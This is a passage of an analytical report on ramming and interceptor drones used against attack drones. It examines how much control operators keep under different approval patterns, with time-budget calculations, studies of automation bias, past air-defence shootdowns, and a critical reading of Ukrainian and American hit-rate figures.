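In the simplest pattern, a pilot flies the interceptor all the way to impact. The Sting and the V1 work this way, and so do Merops and AeroStrike when their crews choose manual control. The pilot watches the target throughout and can turn away at any moment. But this takes skill and a reliable link, and it occupies the pilot for the whole flight. A Merops crew has a commander, one pilot and two technicians, so it can fly only one interceptor by hand at a time. The pilot may also depend on someone else's judgement. *Interceptor Training and Employment* describes a pilot and a navigator who must coordinate, and the navigator could direct the pilot to the wrong aircraft.

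In a second pattern, a person picks the target and the machine finishes the attack. The V2 works this way, by Scher's description, and so does AeroStrike with automated guidance. The pilot no longer has to manage the last seconds, which Rowley called the hardest, but the attack depends on the software following the object the person chose. The person can also choose wrongly, as the operators did in the first Delft attempt.

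In the third pattern, the machine proposes a target and a person approves or rejects it. Blaze is the clearest example. NiDAR can also work this way. In a 2024 exercise in Saudi Arabia, it used radar and camera data to rank threats and recommended an action to the operator, according to Defense Advancement's *MARSS Demonstrates NiDAR C-UAS Solution at Red Sands 2024*.

This pattern can be hard to distinguish from the second. A Bumblebee operator who sees five marked objects selects a target from among them, while one who sees a single marked object can only accept or reject it, though the software may be the same.

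In the fourth pattern, a person activates a defended zone and the machine engages what enters it. People set the zone's boundaries, the kinds of target and the hours of operation beforehand. Nobody has to look at a particular drone before the attack, though a supervisor may be able to stop it. UAS Vision's *New Interceptor Drone has AI Sound Targeting* describes an interceptor from Talon Avionics that comes close to this pattern. Once somebody activates it, it tracks and engages targets without human input at the point of intercept. The company calls this "zero-expertise autonomy" and presents the lack of a confirmation step as an advantage because it saves time and staff.

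NextGenDefense reports that SkyDome, a system from the American company Fortem, intercepted five drones at once, managing flight paths and keeping its own aircraft apart "without human input". This shows that software can coordinate several attacks, but it doesn't establish whether a person had approved the five targets beforehand.

Even with the same software error rate, the third and fourth patterns can lead to different numbers of mistaken attacks. At the quiet base in the earlier example, about 20 of 29 alarms were false. If each attack needs approval, the operator can prevent those 20 mistakes by refusing or not answering. If the machine attacks unless someone objects, the operator has to notice each mistake and stop it in time. With no supervisor, all 20 attacks go ahead unless another safeguard blocks them.

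### One product, several patterns

In Airbus' Bird of Prey, this difference is a setting. The system is a reusable, converted target drone that fires small missiles instead of ramming. In a demonstration in northern Germany in March 2026, it searched for, classified and shot down a one-way attack drone. According to Airbus' *Bird of Prey* (2026), the system requests permission to engage and attacks once the operator grants it "or, depending on the chosen setup, does not intervene". Airbus describes both setups as human oversight, but if the operator is too distracted or overwhelmed to respond, the attack goes ahead only in the second.

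The smaller MARSS rammer, the Interceptor-SR, also has different control arrangements. Macey (2023), in *New Portable Interceptor Neutralizes Hostile Drones*, describes a vehicle-mounted version that a soldier launches with a button and a shoulder-launched version, then still in development, whose operator can abort "at any time". At the reported speed of 60 m/s, a 1 km flight lasts about 17 seconds, which leaves little time to abort. The vehicle-mounted version can reportedly also work fully automatically as a last-ditch defence, reacting in under three seconds. In that mode, a soldier would decide by switching the system on, perhaps hours before a target appeared.

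Whether a person decides to launch sometimes depends on the command system rather than the drone. An EOS spokesperson said the Interceptor can work with any command system comparable to NiDAR (Nishanth P, *Australia's EOS invests in C-UAS capability*). NiDAR may show the operator a recommendation and wait, but another customer's system could send the launch order automatically. The drone would receive the same coordinates and fly the same way in both cases.

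Knowing that Anvil uses Lattice command software doesn't show where a person decides either. The version of Lattice for uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighter jets only proposes actions and does not authorise lethal force, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I*. The Army's fire-control version, as noted earlier, may also assign a weapon. Neither description shows how the Marines will configure Lattice for Anvil.

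Some makers try to build in a limit on autonomy. Perennial reportedly refuses to support fully autonomous engagement, which is a stronger safeguard than an order to the crew because a tired or frightened operator cannot switch on a mode the product lacks. But if the limit exists only in software, a later version could remove it. Talon Avionics advertises that users can update its detection and engagement algorithms in the field. This helps them respond to new threats, but it also means that an older description of the system may no longer be accurate.

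"Human in the loop" on a brochure therefore describes one way of using the product, and the next owner may use it differently. A buyer would learn more by asking what the interceptor does if the operator never responds, and who is authorized to change that setting.

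## How much is an operator's approval worth when there are only seconds?

An operator's approval gives them control over an attack only if they could have refused it for a good reason. To do so, they need time, information the software has not already used, enough knowledge to doubt a recommendation, and a real chance to say no. A crew that detects a slow drone at 3 km has most of a minute to decide, but against a fast jet-powered drone it may have less than five seconds. In that case, limits people set before the attack can give them more control than a click during it.

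### The time budget

Suppose a radar detects a drone at 3 km, and the crew has to stop it at least 500 metres away with an interceptor that flies at 60 m/s. At a speed of v, the drone takes 2,500/v seconds to reach the 500-metre line. The interceptor takes 500/60, or 8.3 seconds, to get there from the launcher. The time left for everything else is

T = 2,500/v − 8.3

At 40 m/s this gives 54 seconds, and at 140 m/s about 9.5. The operator gets only part of that time, because the radar needs several detections to confirm a track and the interceptor needs time to leave the launcher and reach full speed. The table subtracts an assumed five seconds for these delays, then divides the rest among four drones that arrive together.

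| Target speed | Time before the interceptor must leave | After 5 s of delays | Per target, if four arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s | 54 s | 49 s | 12 s |
| 67 m/s (Geran-2 at full speed) | 29 s | 24 s | 6 s |
| 100 m/s (jet-powered Geran-4) | 17 s | 12 s | 3 s |
| 140 m/s | 9.5 s | 4.5 s | 1.1 s |

A faster interceptor gives the operator a little more time. The Ukrainian company Yartura claims 450 km/h (125 m/s) for its Dancer, according to sUAS News' *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor* (2026). At that speed, the interceptor reaches the 500-metre line in 4 seconds, leaving the operator 4.3 seconds more. Even an infinitely fast interceptor would add only 8.3 seconds. Detecting the target at 4 km instead of 3 km adds 7 seconds if the target flies at 140 m/s and 25 seconds if it flies at 40 m/s, so a crew that wants more decision time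 may gain more from a longer-range radar than from a faster interceptor.

### What a meaningful check needs

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) set three conditions for human control over a targeting decision. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. Bode and Watts add that operators should be able to abort. They name speed as one reason why operators cannot deliberate, but do not list time as a separate condition.

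An operator can also refuse only if there is another acceptable way to respond. An operator who doubts a track can ask for another camera view, hold the interceptor back or leave the target to a gun closer in. If the only alternative is to let a possible warhead hit a barracks, the operator will approve almost any interception.

The next table applies these tests to the five points at which a person can decide. Training matters equally at all five, so the table has no column for it. The times for the video and the abort assume a head-on approach in which the operator can first recognise the target at 150 metres.

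| Decision | Time | Information the software may not have used | Can the operator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the track hostile | most of the budget | flight lists, radio calls, a ground camera | yes, and can ask for another look |
| Launch | what is left of the budget | often none, because the screen is the same | yes, but waiting may let the target through |
| Confirm on the interceptor's video | 1.5 s against a 40 m/s target, 0.75 s at 140 m/s | a close view, though from the detector's own camera | yes, if the interceptor waits for an answer |
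| Hand over the steering | part of the same 1.5 or 0.75 s | which object the software has locked on to, if it shows this first | yes, if the lock comes before the command |
| Abort | about 1.1 s or 0.35 s | the same video | only while the link works |

The abort times are shorter because the interceptor needs about 0.4 seconds to turn away. That leaves about a third of a second to recognise a mistake and stop an attack on the faster target, even with no radio delay.

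The best time for a careful check is therefore when the operator declares the track hostile. The operator has the most time then, and can still phone the airfield or look at a list of friendly flights. But even if the declaration is correct, the interceptor's camera may not find the same object.

### Does the video add anything?

The operator sees video from the same camera that the interceptor's onboard detector uses. If a distant bird covers six dark pixels, the operator and the software both have to judge it from those pixels, and they may well make the same mistake. A box around the bird may make the operator's mistake more likely by suggesting that it is a drone. But the video is independent of the radar, so it can show that the interceptor has flown to a different object from the one the radar is tracking.

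*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 Australian experiment on how much such labels affect people. Officer cadets watched filmed scenes in which a person appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct label of the kind recognition software produces, some an incorrect one and some none. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 cadets in the first round. The researchers suspected the pictures were too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

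This suggests that people can ignore a wrong label when they trust their own eyes, although 27 cadets are too few to rule out a moderate effect from the label. The cadets could also misjudge clear footage. When such footage had a wrong label, the chance of a correct decision in the study's model was 94% if a person in uniform carried a rifle, but 32% if the person carried an oddly shaped camera. Most cadets would have shot the person with the camera. An operator who sees an unfamiliar drone or a large bird from an odd angle could make a similar mistake even if the software didn't suggest it.

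A crew with time to spare can sometimes launch early to get a better look at the target. Against the 40 m/s drone, an interceptor that leaves five seconds after detection meets its target about 1,700 metres out. If it turns at 4 g and catches up, it can fly alongside for roughly 15 seconds before the drone crosses the 500-metre line. Against the 140 m/s drone, the crew gets no second look, because the two aircraft pass each other at 200 m/s and the interceptor is too slow to catch up.

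The operator may also have to spend much of the available time finding the target. Instructors quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *У чому полягає найбільша складність у роботі дронів-перехоплювачів* say that the visual search and the hit itself are the hardest parts of an interceptor pilot's job, and that pilots have very little time for any action at more than 300 km/h. Automatic guidance takes over once the interceptor has found the target and caught up with it, so the pilot has to search for the target and check it in the same few seconds.

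### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a great deal of it in a simulated drone-strike task. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember what the mark had been. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

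When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67% of the time. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them it could be wrong. People who changed their minds had started out less confident. In the first experiment, their initial confidence was about 49 on a 100-point scale, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer.

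The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. But like an operator approving a symbol on a map, the participants couldn't go back and check the evidence.

Trained people who can see the evidence do much better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy ten pictures of aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets used the shape of the wings and tail to classify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task.

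On the easier pictures, where participants could check every feature, the study's model predicts that cadets would switch to a wrong AI answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told the advice came from a thoroughly tested source, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets had chosen a military career and the public took the test three years earlier.

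Soldiers can also be too wary of a machine. *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no automation bias but warns against relying on a single study.

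The Israeli result may not apply to interceptors, because an operator who believes that nobody is aboard the target has less reason to hesitate. General caution also doesn't show that an operator can identify the bad recommendations, since one who refuses a tenth of all targets at random still approves 90% of the mistakes.

Time pressure may make wrong automated advice more harmful without making people follow it more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, an experiment on medical image analysis, participants under time pressure did not show automation bias more often, but their performance fell further when they did.

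*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps to explain why results differ so much. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias, and five of those used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks from their own field.

An interceptor operator has the expert's training but often works with little more evidence than Holbrook's participants had. In the West Point and robot experiments, people made their own judgement before they heard the machine's, whereas a counter-drone operator normally sees the software's label first and may never form an independent opinion. None of these experiments had operators approve interceptions while drones were approaching, so they don't provide an error rate for that job.

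Accurate software may also give operators less practice in questioning its labels. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### USS Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending when it was climbing. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked and had shown the aircraft's altitude correctly. It concluded that stress and expecting an attack led the crew to misread information that didn't fit that expectation.

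Kahn and colleagues describe the incident as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output, and say that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The Navy made the narrower finding that Aegis displayed the correct altitude, which is not the same as identifying an airliner. On either account, better use of the machine's data might have prevented the attack.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew failed to catch the error. A British board of inquiry blamed several things, including the broad criteria that Patriot used to recognise such missiles, the rules of engagement and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment. The battery's crew had about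 a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

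These cases are evidence against any simple rule about whether to trust the person or the machine. They also show that more time does not by itself make a check meaningful. The Vincennes crew had several minutes and the Patriot crew had about one minute, far more than the 4.5 seconds in the fastest example above, but neither crew used the time to establish what the aircraft was.

### Has air defence made thin control normal?

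Bode and Watts argue that such failures reflect a wider shift of operators from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied four systems involved in shootdowns of civilian or friendly aircraft, including those on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries. They call the operators' roles "minimal but impossibly complex" because operators have little to do most of the time, but in a crisis must understand a complex system and correct it within seconds.

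At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and Bode and Watts argue that decades of use have made this reduced human role seem appropriate without an open debate about it. A country can then promise meaningful human control in general while accepting a few seconds of supervision in practice. Bode and Watts conclude that specific decisions to attack need a real human check, and that good training is necessary but cannot guarantee one.

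The evidence that operators' checks are weak is stronger than the evidence for a new norm. The four systems were chosen because they failed, so they can show how supervision breaks down but not how often operators stop a mistake. Armed forces may also accept little human control in air defence because incoming missiles leave no alternative, without accepting it elsewhere. Still, the argument fits ramming interceptors well, since they are air defence weapons, their makers advertise reduced operator workload, and a buyer can easily treat an approval button as proof of control.

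*Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that requiring an operator's approval can itself lead to deaths. Its example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that can attack incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, the article argues, a supervised system that fires in a fraction of a second under preset rules may protect more people than one that waits for an operator.

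The strength of this reply depends on how many of the alarms are right. Suppose an operator catches 80% of false alarms, but the delay lets 10% of real attackers through. At the quiet base in the earlier example, with about 20 false alarms and 10 true ones, the operator prevents 16 mistaken interceptions and lets one attacker through. In the mass attack, with 10 false alarms and 475 true ones, the same operator prevents 8 mistaken interceptions and lets about 48 attackers through. Approval is clearly worth having at the quiet base unless that one attacker would do enormous damage, but it is hard to justify in the mass attack unless the false targets include something like an airliner.

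A mistake can harm people even if the intended targets are unmanned, so it is not enough to reply that only a machine is at risk. A mistake destroys only a machine if the interceptor hits a friendly drone that falls on empty ground, but the software may also mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. A light aircraft can fly at 40 or 50 m/s, as a Shahed does, so a radar track at that speed does not prove that nobody is on board. Wreckage can also hurt people on the ground.

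Defenders of automation can also point out that people control the system before an attack, by deciding where, when and against what it may act. This is the most persuasive of the replies, because people can make those decisions slowly and test them in advance.

### One operator, many attacks

Armies want one person to supervise several engagements. James (2025) reports in *New Fire Control Framework Supports Evolving Counter-UAS Demands* that the US Army's new fire-control system, which uses Anduril's Lattice software, should let a single operator manage multiple threats at once. The article draws on the maker's description and doesn't give the number of threats one person can handle.

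Suppose a proper check takes ten seconds. With 49 seconds available, an operator can check four 40 m/s drones that arrive together. A fifth check would finish about a second too late for the interceptor to meet its target outside the 500-metre line. At 140 m/s, the operator can't finish even one check in time. If drones arrive steadily instead, the operator can keep up with six a minute. At seven a minute, a queue forms, and each new target has less time left when the operator reaches it.

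Poor software makes the queue longer. Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, an interview sponsored by the defence company L3Harris, gives the example of a system that produces ten alerts for one object. At ten seconds each, those alerts would take 100 seconds to clear, twice the time available for the slow drone. The interviewee adds that operators often have other systems to watch. L3Harris has an interest in presenting this as a problem that better technology can solve, but merging duplicate alerts would help without taking any decision away from the operator.

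The same pressure exists where nobody has to fire within seconds. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that finds targets for offensive strikes, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate the targets, but the article warns that exhausted staff may end up rubber-stamping them. *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, an advocacy article in the Columbus Free Press, similarly warns that authorisation could become a "procedural checkbox". It offers no evidence that this has happened, but having to review targets as fast as Avengers can find them could have that effect.

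An operator can save time by approving a group of targets together. If twelve drones approach in formation from enemy territory, spending 49 seconds deciding whether they are a raid is better than spending four seconds on each track. But a friendly drone returning along the same route would be approved as a target along with the others. Group approval works best when the tracks have a common origin and the crew knows none of its own aircraft is nearby.

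Giving the operator only a veto allows more attacks to go ahead, but it does not increase the number that one person can check. With four interceptors in the air at once, an operator who studies one video feed for two seconds is not watching the other three, and those attacks continue unless the operator vetoes them.

### When limits set beforehand control more

A commander can decide much of what can happen even if nobody approves individual targets. For example, the commander of an ammunition depot might close the airspace above it from midnight to 2 a.m. and ground all friendly drones. The interceptors may attack only inside a 3 km circle and below 500 metres, and only objects moving faster than a set speed. They may launch at most five times before someone has to reset the system.

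Such limits can prevent as many mistakes as a very good operator. If they exclude nine in ten of the harmless tracks at the quiet base, and those tracks are as likely as the rest to cause false alarms, the base's false alarms fall from about 20 to about two. An operator would have to catch 90% of the mistakes to do as well, which is hard in 4.5 seconds. The cap on launches also limits the damage from a software fault. If the detector began classifying every gull as a drone, the system would waste five interceptors and then stop.

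Limits set in advance give more control than an operator's last-second approval if three conditions hold. First, the machine must be able to measure what the limits refer to. It can measure position, height, speed and the time of day, but no sensor measures whether something is hostile. Second, the area must contain few things that the interceptor should not hit. Third, the situation must stay as it was when the commander set the limits, or someone must be able to suspend them quickly when it changes.

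A base beside a civilian airport in the afternoon fails the last two tests. Light aircraft, police helicopters and hobby drones may all pass nearby, and a medical helicopter can arrive without warning. Limits set at noon can't account for a flight requested at three. An operator who knows about the new flight can prevent a mistake that those limits would permit, if the drone is slow enough to leave time for the check.

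Limits on an automatic mode also have drawbacks. A minimum target speed keeps the interceptor from attacking birds and hovering camera drones, but also from attacking a slow quadcopter carrying a grenade, and an attacker who learns the limit can fly slower. A long time limit also weakens control, because the soldier who switched on the mode may have gone off duty before the interceptor attacks anything.

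A commander can combine automatic attack with operator approval by letting the system attack on its own only within tight limits, for example against fast objects deep inside closed airspace. An operator would decide whether to attack anything slower or close to the edge of the zone. The operator would then have fewer targets, and enough time to judge most of them.

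## How well do these interceptors work, and how do they fail?

In the spring of 2026, interceptor drones in Ukraine destroyed thousands of Russian drones a month, about one for every four interceptor flights. Ukraine's official counts don't separate rammers from interceptors with explosive charges, so they don't show the hit rate for ramming. The US military's announcements about its tests of Anvil and the Bumblebee don't include a hit rate either. An operator's approval can prevent some failures, mainly attacks on the wrong object, but not an interceptor's failure to find its target.

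### Ukraine's official counts

The most useful figures come from Oleksandr Syrskyi, commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, because he reported sorties as well as kills. In February 2026 interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. That is a success rate of about 24% per sortie. In March both numbers rose by nearly 55%, so the rate barely changed. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine boosts drone interception rate by 55%, army chief says* (2026) misleadingly describes the rise in interceptions as a rise in the rate.

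Crews vary widely around this average. The Ukrainian Air Force reviewed more than 300 of its interceptor crews and found that 170 had not shot down a single Shahed in a year, according to Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році*. Some of those crews may have served where few Shaheds pass, so the figure doesn't prove that they lack skill.

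Some interceptors return from a sortie because the crew finds no target, so probably fewer than 4.2 are lost per kill. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 each, so losing all 4.2 would cost $12,600 to $21,000 per kill. Delo.ua's example, which uses invented numbers, also includes the cost of radars and crews. In it, 100 kills take 200 interceptors at $10,000 each and $400,000 in other costs, which comes to $24,000 per kill.

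The sortie count may also be incomplete. Military Times reports that front-line units received over 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January, but February's sorties averaged only 225 a day. Units could also have been stockpiling interceptors or using many of them for training, which would help explain the gap.

Interceptors' share of all kills is a separate measure. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of the Air Force put it at 30% at the end of winter. He later told the broadcaster Suspilne, in comments relayed by UNIAN, that the share was about 40% and had been slightly higher the year before. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier description of 30% as a mark the force had "already reached". The two figures may cover different targets or periods.

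Monthly totals are also hard to compare. The April total in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026) includes kills by helicopter crews, who destroyed more than 500 drones that month. For May, Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s small air defense network downs 3,500 drones in May* attributes the kills to small air defence in the headline but to interceptors in the text. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in May that interceptor drones had doubled their success rate against Shaheds in four months, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026). He gave no starting figure, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 35% to 70%.

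Ukraine has better evidence for individual kills than for hit rates. Troops record every hit on video in the DELTA battlefield system, and the defence innovation cluster Brave1 verifies it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). By 22 October the year's count had reached 408,000 drones, including nearly 125,000 multirotors and more than 35,000 of the Shahed type. The ministry doesn't break this down by weapon, and videos of hits leave out the misses. But troops entered 1.8 million mission results in DELTA in September, so the armed forces may already have the data to calculate a hit rate.

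Even official totals for the same month can differ by thousands. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shaheds, Gerberas and decoys. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's count as 4,859, which apparently includes only Shaheds. The difference is about a third of the larger total, which fits Military Times' estimate that Gerberas and decoys make up roughly a third of Russia's mass attacks.

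None of these counts gives the share of interceptors that pilots flew by hand. The Public's *За місяць українські перехоплювачі знищили понад 2,3 тисячі повітряних цілей* reports that Syrskyi wants more interceptors with automatic guidance. But people evidently still do much of the flying. The maker of the Sting told RBC-Ukraine that in combat trials of a faster version, the Sting S, crews destroyed most jet-powered targets using its remote-control system.

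### One campaign, four percentages

In January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claimed a "mission success rate exceeding 60%" for interceptor drones in *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The council didn't define a mission, and February's figures give only 24% per sortie. Both figures can be correct if the council counted success per target. For example, if crews launch 150 interceptors at 60 Shaheds and destroy 36, they destroy 60% of their targets, but only 24% of their sorties succeed.

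| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kills per launch | 36 of 150 | 24% |
| Kills per target attacked | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| Kills per Shahed in the region | 36 of 100 | 36% |
| Interceptors' share of all kills | 36 of 51 | 71% |

A maker could advertise 71% and a critic could quote 24%, and both would be using real figures. A crew deciding how many interceptors to stock needs the rate per launch, while people living near the target care more about the 49 Shaheds that got through.

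Alongside the national figures for February, Syrskyi said that the share of Shaheds destroyed by interceptors over Kyiv and its outskirts exceeded 70%. Ukrinform took this to mean more than 70% of the Shaheds over the city, and Military Times more than 70% of those shot down. If Military Times is right, the figure doesn't show how many Shaheds got through. Either way, it covers one well-defended city and one type of target, whereas the 24% covers the whole country and many types.

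Other units use other measures. The National Guard's commander said its crews sometimes shot down over 10% of Shaheds, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *National Guard commander*. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps reported destroying 9 of the 16 Shaheds (56%) in its sector one September. With so few targets, the corps' underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU’s Alfa sets record for shooting down enemy aircraft-type UAVs* claims the "highest efficiency rate" for a unit that downed 2,220 drones in 2025, but doesn't give the number of launches needed to calculate that rate.

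A more serious mistake is to credit interceptors with every drone that air defences stop. UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026) does this in its headline. The article reports that Ukraine stopped more than 1,500 of over 2,730 jet-powered drones in September, but that count includes drones stopped by jamming.

That combined rate also varies widely by period. It was 55% for all of September, but 84% in the Air Force's report of 30 September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). It was 66% in October and 77.4% for the week of 22 to 28 November, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. The next night it was 59%, or 55 of 93, according to UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces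 shot down* (2026), although some drones were still in the air when the Air Force published its count. The monthly and weekly figures suggest that Ukraine's defences as a whole are getting better against jet-powered drones, but they don't show how much of the improvement is due to interceptors.

Results also depend on the weather and on the target's countermeasures. Cherevashenko expected interceptors' share of kills to grow as the weather improved. He also described Russian drones with light, sound and movement sensors that start to manoeuvre when a searchlight finds them or the noise around them rises. Others carry rear-facing infrared lights meant to blind interceptor pilots, according to Military Times. A hit rate measured in clear weather against drones that fly straight would be a poor guide to how interceptors perform on a foggy night against drones with these countermeasures. The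 official totals don't separate day from night or good weather from bad.

### The American tests

The American record is much thinner, but it does concern ramming. *Falcon Peak* (Stewart, 2025), a photo caption from an exercise at Eglin in Florida, states that Anvil intercepted a target drone "during multiple demonstrations". Anvil also destroyed its targets in the Arizona demonstration mentioned earlier, held at Yuma on 10 March 2026. Neither the caption nor the account from Marine Corps Systems Command gives the number of launches or misses, the targets' speed, or whether they tried to escape, so the two sources show that Anvil can hit a drone but not how often it does.

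The most informative account is CBS News' *82nd Airborne soldiers train on drone-countering maneuvers used in Ukraine*, whose reporters watched training at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in April. Pairs of hand-flown Bumblebee V1s took turns attacking a third, hovering drone. Some flew straight past it. Two collisions failed to bring the target down completely, so contact alone doesn't guarantee a kill.

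These soldiers had just started training, on what an official called "Day One". Sergeant Major Rowley said trainees' feedback suggested that an operator needs about 40 hours of training to become effective. The misses are therefore better evidence of the soldiers' inexperience than of flaws in the V2's automatic guidance. But a hovering drone is about the easiest target for an interceptor, and the Army had not yet added jamming.

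The U.S. Department of War described a V2 test at the same base on 22 April without giving a hit rate. In its photo captions, the department calls autonomous target identification and interception "under development", but Rowley, in the same release, describes the V2 locking on and engaging by itself. Defense Daily's *Army Begins Evaluating Bumble Bee Drone Interceptor With Autonomous Kill Capability* reports that the event was meant to guide the V2's development before production, so the missing hit rate is less surprising.

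The five-day exercise at Fort Benning in July was a chance to gather better data. The task force also assessed software from the company DRACOE, Scher reported, that automates target drones for training and could let crews repeat the same attack many times and compare the results. Scher gives no hit rate from Fort Benning but quotes the task force's director calling the V2 a "reliable interceptor".

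### Makers' claims and a sceptic

In press text for the Dancer published by sUAS News, Yartura promises that the drone will keep attacking until it hits and that its 1 kg explosive charge "guarantees catastrophic structural damage". The text includes no results against real targets. The stated impact energy of over 53 kJ is the Dancer's own kinetic energy at 450 km/h. If the Dancer hit a 200 kg Shahed from behind at that speed while the Shahed was flying at 50 m/s, only about 18.5 kJ would be available in the collision.

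Another Ukrainian company, SkyFall, claims that its P1-SUN Jetkiller destroyed more than ten jet-powered drones in combat trials, according to RBC-Ukraine. Without the number of launches, the success rate can't be calculated. Kyrylo Liukov heads drone technology at the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, which buys interceptors for the armed forces. He told RBC-Ukraine that conventional models succeed against jet-powered drones only in exceptional cases.

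Marc Lange, who writes on Substack as techwars (2026) and describes himself as one of the few people who test these products critically, wrote on 28 October that most demonstrations have no takedowns or "only very few". He blames sensors and AI software that are hard to train and often glitch, and buyers who know too little about machine learning to notice. Lange works in the field, but he names no demonstrations and gives no counts, and his post also advertised his new series of articles.

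Lange could be right about demonstrations even though Ukraine has made thousands of kills. At a hit rate of 24% per launch, a demonstration with three launches has a 44% chance of producing no hits. A perfect demonstration also proves little, because an interceptor that hits only 40% of the time would score three out of three in about one demonstration in sixteen, and the maker can choose which one to publish. An outside tester could settle the dispute by publishing the result of every launch against targets the maker had not chosen. Neither Lange nor the makers provide such a record.

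### Targets that escape

About three-quarters of February's sorties ended without a kill. Syrskyi's figures don't show how many crews never found their target, missed it or turned back. RBC-Ukraine lists speed, altitude, onboard jamming equipment, weather and a shortage of trained crews as reasons jet-powered drones get through. The Sting's stated top speed is 280 km/h and the jet-powered drones exceed 400 km/h, so speed alone rules out many chases from behind.

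Waiting for human approval further delays an interceptor that is already late. A person can still help by recognising early that the interceptor won't arrive in time and passing the target to a missile crew.

Approval could not have prevented the misses at Fort Bragg either, because the soldiers had the right target. But they could send the second drone after the first failed. In combat, an operator who watches the result can also send another interceptor, if one is ready and the target is slow enough.

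### Party balloons over El Paso

The Delft operators mistook a bird or another aircraft for their target during an interceptor test. A better-known mistake happened at El Paso, Texas, in February 2026, but it involved no interceptor drone, so it is evidence about identification, not ramming.

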